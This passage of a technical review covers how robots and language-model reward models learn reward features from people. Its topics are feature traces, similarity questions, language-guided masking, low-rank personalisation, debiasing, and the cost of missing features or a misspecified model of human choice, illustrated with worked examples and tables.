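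Features that vary together could cause such mistakes. If every path that keeps the cup upright also avoids the laptop, someone who attends only to the cup will keep both features steady, and the robot won't ask about the laptop. Overlooking a feature in this way does no harm until the objects move. Similarly, in simulation, demonstrators who ignored height above the table still produced a reward that scored well from the start, apparently because attending to the other three features also controlled height.

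### Asking which movements are alike

Teaching by trace requires a person to break their preferences down into separate features. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, avoid this by showing people three trajectories and asking which two are most similar. A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training pulls the two similar trajectories together and pushes the third away. If P and Q are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the loss is

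max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin.

Suppose the three paths score (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on closeness and tilt. Someone who cares only about closeness to the laptop pairs the first two, which are equally close to it, whether they want the cup near or far. Their answer shows that closeness matters to them and tilt doesn't.

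Someone who cares equally about closeness and tilt has no good answer, because the first path is equally far from the other two. Answering means deciding which difference is bigger, which depends on how much each feature matters. Some participants reported struggling with this trade-off. Similarity questions therefore don't completely separate features from weights. Even if the answers determined every distance, they wouldn't determine the features exactly, because rotating the whole space leaves all the distances unchanged. For ten features, knowing every distance would reduce the free numbers in the matrix M from 100 to 45. The individual features may therefore not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

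In simulation, a robot learned new preferences more accurately with features trained on 1,000 similarity questions than with any alternative tested. With 100 questions, the method did no better than the alternatives on the more complex task. Networks that learned their features from preferences between trajectories often did worse than networks with random features, probably because they had picked up spurious correlations. This last result supports asking about features directly.

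Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. Features learned from their pooled answers predicted the true features about twice as well as random features did, but improved the learned preferences much less than in simulation.

### Describing what matters in words

A sentence is easier to give than ten traces or a hundred comparisons. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks each number in the robot's description of the scene as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward for changing:

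penalty = average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not.

This penalty breaks the tie between the cup rewards −4x₁, −4x₂ and −2x₁ − 2x₂. If tilt is marked irrelevant and the noise averages 0.5, the penalty is 0 for −4x₁, 2 for −4x₂ and 1 for the mixture. But if the language model had marked closeness irrelevant by mistake, the penalty would favour −4x₂ by the same margin.

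Hwang and colleagues tested the method on 242 simulated preferences, covering every way of liking, disliking or ignoring five features. A model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked when the marks were perfect but did badly when a language model supplied them, because the reward could not use a number deleted by mistake. The penalty only makes the reward less likely to depend on a number, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can override it.

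People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. A language model then compares the demonstration with the shortest path and generates possible meanings. For six simple preferences, each about a single object, these included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time.

| Instruction | Marked relevant and really relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
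| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many false marks but also lost a few relevant numbers. Losing a relevant number is probably the worse error, because training then discourages the reward from depending on something the person cares about. The language model also infers the missing words from the demonstration, so the original ambiguity remains. If the path avoids both the laptop and the person sitting beside it, "Stay away" could refer to either.

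*Masked IRL* adjusts which parts of a fixed description count, while *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets corrections change the features themselves. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The method, called FLEX, then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX above that method for understanding what they meant.

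Widening "laptop" to "electronics" goes beyond what the user said. The correction is consistent with worrying about all electronics or only about this laptop, and the language model picks the reading that most people would share. This choice is a prior, like those in Bayesian methods, and it is usually sensible. But if someone also wanted the coffee kept away from the wooden bowl because it was a present, FLEX would probably remove the bowl as irrelevant unless they mentioned it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that relying on a language model's common sense breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A newer model than the GPT-4o used in the experiments would probably misread fewer instructions, but it would still lack any information about the present that the user hadn't provided.

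FLEX also assumes that corrections concern only which features matter, so it ignores what "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies about the feature's weight.

### Do people know which features they use?

In nearly all of these user studies, the researchers told participants what to care about. Bobu and colleagues described each feature and showed a picture of it before anyone taught it. Merker and colleagues listed all four goals before each condition, and participants in the FLEX study corrected the robot until it matched a preference they had been given. The *SIRL* study also explained its two features in advance, and Bobu and colleagues admit that they "almost 'engineered'" what participants had in mind. Only the drivers in Katz and colleagues' study expressed their own preferences, and even then a network, rather than the drivers, identified the feature.

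There is reasonable evidence that people can convey a feature once they have it in mind, sometimes with a handful of traces or a single sentence, but much less that they can work out which features shape their own preferences. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that people might not know how to teach it. Someone may be uneasy about how a robot arm moves near them without knowing whether the cause is its speed, height or direction of approach. They could still say which of two movements they prefer, but the robot would again have to learn the features and the weights from the same answers.

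## Do several tasks or several people reveal the features they share?

When people care about the same features in different proportions, their rewards together show a pattern that no single person's reward contains. Suppose Ann wants the cup kept away from the laptop, Ben wants it kept upright, and Cal wants both but cares more about tilt. As before, x₁ is closeness to the laptop and x₂ is tilt.

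| Path (x₁, x₂) | Ann: −4x₁ | Ben: −4x₂ | Cal: −x₁ − 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.6 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −3.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

Cal's column is a quarter of Ann's plus three quarters of Ben's. Once we know Ann's and Ben's rewards for every path, those two weights give us Cal's, however many paths there are.

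Each person's reward can be written as a column of a matrix R. If every reward is a weighted sum of the same K features, then R = UA, where the columns of U are the features and the columns of A are the people's weights. R has rank at most K, so at most K of its columns are independent and the rest are weighted sums of those. If people's weights vary enough, the columns of R span the same space as the features. One person supplies only one column, which a single feature can always explain, but two features are much less likely to fit a hundred people's rewards by accident.

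Finding the space doesn't determine the features, because any invertible matrix M turns one set of features into another for the same space. The learner also observes behaviour rather than R, so it has to infer the rewards and their common structure together.

### A reward that changes over time

One agent can supply several rewards if what it wants changes. In their 2025 work on an agent whose desire for home and water varies, Shehab and colleagues give the reward at each time step its own column and look for the matrix of lowest rank that fits the behaviour:

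minimise rank [r₀ r₁ … r_{T−1}], subject to r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′)] + v_t(s)

The constraint is Cao and colleagues' formula applied at every step, with v set to zero after the last one. The grid has 25 squares and five actions, and the agent takes 50 steps, so the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. Of these 6,250 degrees of freedom, 5,000 are determined by the policy, and the other 1,250 are the free values of v. But if the reward is written as a matrix with 125 rows, one for each pair of square and action, and 50 columns, one for each step, a matrix of rank two has only 346 free numbers. Few wrong rewards of rank two will therefore fit the policy.

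Some always do, because adding a constant to the home feature changes neither the agent's behaviour nor the rank.

Rank is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. Shehab and colleagues therefore minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how much the matrix varies in each independent direction, and rank counts the ones that aren't zero. Replacing the count with the sum makes the problem convex, but it also favours small rewards. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 3 has a lower rank than a matrix with two singular values of 1, but a larger nuclear norm. The substitution seems to have done no harm in these experiments.

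The recovered features matched home and water closely, and more cleanly than those from an earlier method for rewards that change over time, though that method could handle far fewer demonstrations. The match depended on aligning the recovered features with the true ones, so it shows that home and water lie in the recovered space, but not that the method would have identified them without that alignment.

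Planning doesn't require the individual features, so a fairer test is whether the learned rewards transfer. Shehab and colleagues took rewards learned on an open grid and computed the best policies for two altered grids, one with walls and one with sticky squares, where the agent stayed put with probability 0.8 whatever action it chose. They then measured how well those policies predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward. Scores nearer zero indicate better predictions.

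| Source of the policy | Walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed 94 per cent of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward on the grid with walls, and 73 per cent on the sticky grid. Both older methods did worse than copying on the grid with walls. But the learner had the agent's exact policy from the open grid, which no real learner would have.

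A companion experiment gives an idea of how estimating the policy instead affects accuracy. Here the reward switched five times in 50 steps and stayed fixed between switches. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain it, and they prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. They scored the result on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance averages 0.

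| Trajectories | Match with the true intervals | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The method needs this much data because it must allow for errors in the estimated policy. If visits are spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits to each square at each time step. The method must then tolerate an error of about 0.14 in the log probability of an action the agent takes one time in five. The rewards changed by random amounts of at most 0.1 to 0.4 at each switch, so this tolerance hid many of the changes. With 8 million trajectories, the tolerance falls to about 0.02. When the method got the number of switches wrong, it always reported too few.

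This experiment had no features to find, so it doesn't measure how much data the low-rank method needs. But that method starts from the same estimated probabilities, and small errors in them can destroy the low-rank structure it is meant to find.

### One set of features for many people

A single household won't give a robot 200,000 demonstrations, but developers of language models can pool comparisons from many users. They usually fit one reward to all the comparisons, which collapses differing preferences into a generic reward (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, choosing the more popular answer still disappoints nearly half of them.

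Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let each person h have their own weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and φ is a network, shared by everyone, with d outputs. Training adjusts φ and the raters' weights together. When a new user arrives, the learner freezes φ and fits only that user's weights to a few comparisons. Fitting those weights is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem.

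Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in training can be from its average loss on new people. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. The loss ranges from 0 to 1. More comparisons per rater reduce W/n but don't change B. Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. A total of 1,000 comparisons from 20 raters gives a bound of 0.150, and unlimited comparisons from the same raters reduce it only to 0.148. One comparison from each of 1,000 raters gives a bound of 0.020.

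The bound therefore favours asking as many people as possible, but a learner can't find the shared features from one comparison per person, because any features can explain a single choice if that person is given suitable weights. With 32 features and no limit on the weights, the learner can usually fit any 32 choices by one person perfectly. Poor features fail to fit only when the same person makes more choices than that, or when the learner restricts the weights. The bound doesn't show whether the learner has found the right features, because it concerns only how reliable the training loss is.

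Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted that user's other choices about 70 per cent of the time, averaged over 500 users. They also trained an ordinary reward model without data on who had made each choice, then refitted its final layer to each new user. This did no better than a model with no personalisation. Both approaches adapt to a user by changing weights on fixed features, so the difference must lie in the features, and the useful ones emerged only when training distinguished between the people making the choices.

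The simulated users had 13 features, but the model predicted well with 32. Good predictions therefore don't show that each learned feature corresponds to something users care about. A more realistic test used existing reward models as the users. The shared-feature model usually matched or beat the alternatives, although Barreto and colleagues had removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed.

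### Making the factorisation stable

Two other groups arrived at the same model independently. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call theirs PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They found it hard to train because the reward multiplies unknown features by unknown weights. The result depended heavily on the random starting values, and either the features or the weights tended to become very large.

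Training starts from the directions that account for most of the disagreement between users. A singular value decomposition finds these directions in a table of the users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Training also penalises large user weights. Over ten training runs, leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more, and the decomposition mattered most for new users.

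Neither the penalty nor the decomposition makes the features unique. The penalty stabilizes training but doesn't fix a scale, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every weight by ten lowers the penalty without changing the rewards. The decomposition ranks axes by how much disagreement they explain, so if formality and brevity explained equal amounts, it could just as well return two blends of them.

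Still, the learned axes can be recognisable. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users with preferences drawn from seven attributes, then asked GPT-4 to label each learned axis from the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", both close to attributes used in the simulation.

For each question to a new user, PReF picks the pair of answers whose predicted preference is least certain. If every question so far has contrasted formal with informal answers, the next might contrast long with short ones. PReF did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 chosen at random. In a study with 28 volunteers, it learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons and then produced personalised answers to 15 further prompts. Volunteers preferred these to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time (95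 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users, so features learned from one population can evidently be useful to another.

In the other version, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so everyone's reward is a mixture of a few basis rewards. This restricts M but doesn't determine it uniquely. For example, we can replace basis rewards b₁ and b₂ with 1.2b₁ − 0.2b₂ and 1.2b₂ − 0.2b₁, which are further apart, and move everyone's weights towards the middle to compensate. Someone whose weights were (1, 0) now has weights of about (0.86, 0.14) and the same reward as before.

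Bose and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. They learned the basis from 643 people and fitted weights for another 643, with only about four comparisons per person.

| Accuracy for new people | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64.3% | 66.7% |

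The gain on summaries is much smaller, perhaps because people disagree less about what makes a good summary.

Shenfeld and colleagues considered the original PRISM data unsuitable for their method because the participants hadn't rated the same answers. When two people rate answers to different questions, a learner can't easily tell whether their ratings differ because of the people or the questions. They added simulated ratings so that each prompt had 50. Bose and colleagues didn't need this overlap because they started with a trained reward model that already represented every answer as 4,096 numbers. Much of the feature learning had therefore happened in pretraining. They froze that representation and learned only the few directions in it along which people disagree.

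*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) doesn't learn the features from choices at all. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and names 20 features such as humour. A smaller model scores every possible answer on each feature, and the learner fits only the user's weights. On questions with four possible answers, this predicted a user's choice 75.3 per cent of the time after 50 examples, compared with 72.0 per cent for a full reward model trained separately for each user. Since the features are fixed, M can't mix the weights. But GPT-4o also simulated the users' choices, so the features it named may have suited these users better than they would suit real people.

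### From a shared space to single features

Theory from outside reward learning explains when tasks can identify the features. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) considers a learner that predicts the outcomes of many tasks from one set of features, with different weights for each task. If the tasks' weights and the examples both vary in enough independent directions, the learner recovers the features up to an invertible linear map M. The tasks then determine the space the features span, but they don't narrow down which invertible M it is.

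The paper then assumes that each task uses only some of the features. Suppose six people have the weights below on the earlier features u₁ (distance from the laptop) and u₂ (how upright the cup is). A learner that finds u₁ and u₁ + u₂ instead of u₁ and u₂ needs more nonzero weights to reproduce the six rewards.

| Who | Weights on u₁ and u₂ | Weights on u₁ and u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Care only about distance | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 0) and (1, 0) |
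| Care only about the cup being upright | (0, 1) and (0, 3) | (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) |
| Care about both | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 1) and (−2, 3) |
| Weights that aren't zero | 8 | 10 |

A learner that minimizes the number of non-zero weights will select the true features, leaving only their order and scale undetermined. This works because the people who care about both features weight them in different proportions. If they all used a ratio of two to one, 2u₁ + u₂ would look like a single feature. The method also fails if everyone cares about every feature, because the true weights then contain no zeros. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) applies a similar preference for sparsity to reward models to make their learned components easier to read and recombine.

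Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, use sparsity for a more modest purpose, to separate what people value from spurious influences on their ratings, such as the length of an answer. In their example, one rater's scores depend on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, so only features 3 and 4 affect both. Ng and colleagues prove that a learner can recover this shared block if it has enough varied raters and limits how many features it uses, both for each rater and in total. The learner can't separate feature 3 from feature 4, but a reward model doesn't require this separation.

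The shared block consists of people's real values only if every rater uses all the features that really matter and no spurious feature influences every rater. The theorem also assumes that each rater's reward is linear in the features and that the learner sees noisy scores, whereas most preference data consist of comparisons.

Adding raters makes one of these conditions easier to meet and the other harder. Suppose 90 per cent of raters are swayed by a confident tone and 99 per cent care about accuracy. With 50 raters, there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that a confident tone sways them all, but the chance that they all care about accuracy is just 61 per cent. With 200 raters, the chance that they all care about accuracy falls to 13 per cent. A single rater who doesn't care about accuracy removes it from the shared block, so a practical method would probably need to look for features that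 most people share.

### When everyone shares the same bias

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature is indistinguishable from a real value if it influences everyone. If all raters prefer longer answers, length belongs to the shared block just as accuracy does. Recruiting more raters with the same preference only strengthens the evidence that length belongs there.

The low-rank methods have the same difficulty. If everyone weights accuracy and length two to one, the learner can't use disagreements between people to separate them, and it finds one feature, 2 × accuracy + length. If the ratio varies from person to person, the learner can recover a space that contains both, but the choices don't show that valuing length is a mistake. This is a plausible explanation for the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues couldn't remove by averaging reward models, since the people who compared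 the summaries slightly preferred longer ones.

Disagreement between users doesn't prove bias, either. If half of a service's users like jokes and half don't, a personalised reward model will learn humour as a feature, while a method that keeps only the shared block will discard it as spurious. The same data support both treatments, so someone has to decide whether a taste for jokes is a preference to respect or an error in the ratings. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and separates what users have in common from where they diverge. This makes the decision easier to inspect but doesn't settle it.

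Outside information can resolve the ambiguity. Ng and colleagues prove another theorem for cases where the learner has a record of the suspected bias, such as the length of each answer. The learner looks for features that are statistically independent of that record and fits the reward to those alone. All their experiments test this method, not the theorem about many raters. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in training and then varied how often the phrase went with the better answer. At worst, their reward model chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a standard one. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Their model's worst result was 60 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the standard one.

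The researchers knew what to record because they had planted both biases. Even with the right record, the method can remove too much. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, accuracy isn't independent of length, so a learner that follows the rule strictly will discard accuracy along with length.

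## What is lost by fixing a small set of features in advance?

A short list of features can make the reward unique. But if the list leaves out something the person cares about, that reward is wrong, and more data only makes the robot more confident in it.

Cal, from the earlier example, has the reward −x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is the cup's closeness to the laptop and x₂ is its tilt. Suppose the robot's reward model includes closeness but not tilt. In some of Cal's choices, the paths score (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). The path farther from the laptop also tilts the cup less, and Cal takes it 91.7 per cent of the time. In others, the paths score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The farther path now tilts the cup more, and Cal takes it only 23.1 per cent of the time. The robot can't tell these two kinds of choice apart, because closeness differs by 0.6 in both, so it can only fit how often Cal takes the farther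 path overall.

| Choices in which the features move together | How often Cal takes the farther path | Weight the robot learns for closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.7% | −4.00 |
| 90% | 84.8% | −2.87 |
| 50% | 57.4% | −0.50 |
| 0% | 23.1% | +2.00 |

Cal's true weight on closeness is −1 in every row. With 10,000 choices of the first kind, the robot's estimate of −4 has a standard error of only 0.06. If the features then stop varying together, the robot expects Cal to take the farther path 91.7 per cent of the time instead of 23.1 per cent. In the last row, the robot concludes that Cal wants the cup near the laptop.

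Economists call this omitted-variable bias. If tilt always changes by c times as much as closeness, the robot learns w₁ + c·w₂, which is −4 when c is 1 and +2 when c is −1. The third row shows a different effect, where closeness and tilt are unrelated but the robot still learns only half of Cal's weight. Tilt drives many of the choices, so they look erratic to the robot, and under the Boltzmann model erratic choices imply a weak preference.

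### Too few features or too many?

Leaving tilt out causes approximation error, the gap between the person's reward and the best one the robot can represent. Adding tilt removes this gap but increases estimation error and, if the two features always vary together, makes the true reward ambiguous again.

Dee cares a lot about the laptop (weight −4) and very little about tilt (weight −0.5). If two paths are equally far from the laptop, but tilt is 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, the first is worth 1.8 more to Cal and 0.3 more to Dee. The table gives the approximate expected squared error in the robot's estimate of this difference in value. "Varied" choices are an even mix of the two kinds above. In the last row, the robot splits the weight evenly, as it would under a penalty on squared weights.

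| What the robot knows | Error for Cal | Error for Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness only, any number of choices | 3.24 | 0.09 |
| Both features, 100 varied choices | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Both features, 10,000 varied choices | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Both features, unlimited choices in which they move together | 0.36 | 1.10 |

For Cal, approximation error is by far the largest. For Dee, estimation error is larger at first, and the robot does better without tilt until it has seen about 150 varied choices. If the features always move together, ambiguity is the main source of error for Dee, and the robot that uses only closeness does better no matter how many choices it sees.

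The robot can't tell from choices of that last kind whether it is dealing with Cal or Dee. Cal takes the farther path 91.7 per cent of the time and Dee 93.7 per cent, and a robot with one feature can fit either figure as well as a robot with two. A short list of features is a good choice when data are scarce or the features always vary together, but only if the designer has some other reason to think the missing features hardly matter.

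When the data are varied enough, a few unnecessary features may do little harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a leader agent that must infer another agent's reward. The leader's average return was −131.8 with two useless features added to the reward model and −130.9 with five. The difference is within the variation between runs, and both results are better than the paper's "No-Influence" baseline. The paper warns that in continuous environments the chosen features limit how good the recovered reward can be.

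A listed feature can also have the wrong values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers people who choose according to the exact features while the learner fits its weights using perturbed ones. The gradient at the true weights averages zero with exact features but generally doesn't with perturbed ones, so training moves away from the true weights even with unlimited data.

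Theory about estimation error doesn't address the other two errors. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the learner estimates the expert's policy accurately, at least one reward that fits the estimate is close to the true one, but the theorem doesn't identify which one.

### How much can the wrong features hide?

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the danger of a missing feature with a number they call the teaching risk. The teacher's reward is w·φ(s), with w scaled to length one. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or blend them. The teaching risk is

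ρ = the largest value of w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

If Av = 0, the learner can't see a change of v in the features, so ρ is the most reward that an invisible change of size one can gain or lose. If A drops some features, ρ is the length of the vector of their weights. Dropping tilt gives a teaching risk of 0.95 for Cal and 0.12 for Dee.

If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts to within ε, as measured by its own features, then its true return differs from the teacher's by less than

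ε/σ + ρD

Here D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ measures how much A shrinks the differences that the learner can observe. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change ρD.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem using a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. Heading left and alternating between the first two visits the middle cell just as often, so a learner can match the teacher perfectly and still end up at the wrong end of the row. A teacher who knows what the learner sees can therefore teach better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy, which heads for the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the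 learner alternates between the second and third cells, and a learner that chooses it loses much less than one that ends up in the first two.

On a grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices A and had them imitate an optimal teacher. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even when it was high, so the bound is pessimistic. A robot also can't calculate its own teaching risk, because that requires the person's true weights.

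A learner that lacks a feature may still be able to detect the gap, because the expert will seem to make mistakes. Haug and colleagues prove that if ρ is above zero, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every non-trivial reward the learner can express. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. When Cal's only options are the two paths on which closeness and tilt move together, this set is a line segment, so the assumption fails. Someone with Cal's preferences who always took the better path would look like a perfect optimiser to a robot whose only feature is closeness.

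### When low confidence gives a missing feature away

The robot that asked for feature traces judged its confidence from single pushes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, also apply the idea to whole demonstrations. Their robot infers the weights and β together:

P(w, β | τ) ∝ P(w, β) · exp(β w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w, β)

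Fixing the length of w at one gives β a definite scale. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every possible w, the robot concludes that none of its explanations fits.

Twelve people guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of those features, the robot spread its belief over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

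The check failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. Paths that ignored the laptop still produced low confidence. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence was lower than when it had the right feature, but it still leaned towards the laptop explanation.

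The opposite mistake also occurred, where a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to recover the correct weights.

Cal's choices show how narrow the check can be. With one feature, w is either −1 or +1, so β is the size of the weight the robot learned. In the four rows of the first table, β is 4, 2.87, 0.5 and 2, so a threshold of 1 would flag only the third. In the first row, the robot is as confident as it would be with someone who had a weight of −4 on closeness and didn't care about tilt. In the last row, it is fairly confident of a preference that Cal doesn't have.

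A robot with low confidence can at least avoid learning the wrong thing. In a second study with 12 people, Bobu and colleagues compared a robot that learned from every physical correction with a more cautious one that learned less when β was low. When people corrected the cup's angle and the robots had no feature for it, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted. When the robots had the relevant feature, the two performed about equally well. But the cautious robot still had no feature for the angle in the first case, and someone would have to teach it one.

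Adding flexibility weakens the check because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, it takes many varied demonstrations to find out that no reward in a large class explains them all. Other warning signs have the narrower purpose of detecting neglected features. The robot built by Merker and colleagues can find a neglected feature only if it is already on the robot's list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the same limit. It detects neglected features in a similar way and directs a person's attention to them while the person compares trajectories.

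### Careless experts or missing records?

Low confidence can arise because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the features omit something the demonstrator used. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A planner that maximized this reward would give everyone B.

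Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors are nearly always right, and ask how much missing information it would take to explain their choices. They first fit one reward to all the records and freeze it. Then they give each patient n an adjustment zₙ to that reward and look for the smallest adjustments that make the treatments look nearly optimal:

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to a limit on the mismatch between predicted and actual treatments

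The researchers had to specify exactly how zₙ enters the reward, because otherwise the size of zₙ would be as arbitrary as the scale of a learned feature. In their experiments, the total adjustment grew in proportion to the amount of relevant information they had removed.

The method doesn't recover the blood pressure readings. It also can't show that the doctors were right, because with large enough adjustments, hidden information can explain any sequence of treatments, including one full of mistakes. But a large total adjustment is a good reason to improve the records before using them for training.

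Varied data can sometimes separate the two explanations. In the third row of Cal's table, Cal takes the farther path 91.7 per cent of the time in one kind of choice and 23.1 per cent in the other, a clear pattern that a single value of β hides. Someone who was careless and cared only about the laptop would take it equally often in both. To notice the difference, the robot would have to record what else differed between the paths, even if it didn't yet treat tilt as a feature.

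### A wrong model of how people choose

A robot with a complete list of features can still learn the wrong reward if its model of how people act on their preferences is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, isolate this error by assuming that the true reward is among those the learner considers. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means both rank all policies the same way and 1 means the rankings are opposite.

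*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a wrong value of β doesn't affect the ranking, since it only rescales the reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 in any environment where actions matter. The same is true when the model of where actions lead is slightly wrong.

For example, in the world of L and R, suppose a person chooses at random and has a discount factor of 0.5, but the learner uses 0.51. One reward that fits the person's choices is v(s) − 0.51v(s′), with v equal to 1,000 at L and 0 at R. If the discount factor really were 0.51, this reward would be pure shaping and therefore harmless. At 0.5, all of it is shaping except −0.01v(s′), which is a penalty of 10 for every arrival at L. A robot that plans with the correct discount factor will therefore avoid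 L, even though the person is indifferent between L and R.

This is a worst case, and a learner biased towards small rewards would not choose v = 1,000 here. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, but their argument relies on preferences that are almost too weak to affect behaviour. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on tilt produce almost identical choices but opposite rankings. Reversing such a preference counts as the largest possible error on their scale, though it would matter very little to the person.

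More hopeful results depend on stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. Skalse also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the reward, but a better model reduced them. Learning the model from the same behaviour as the reward is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions always exist for a learner that looks for the simplest combination of model and reward.

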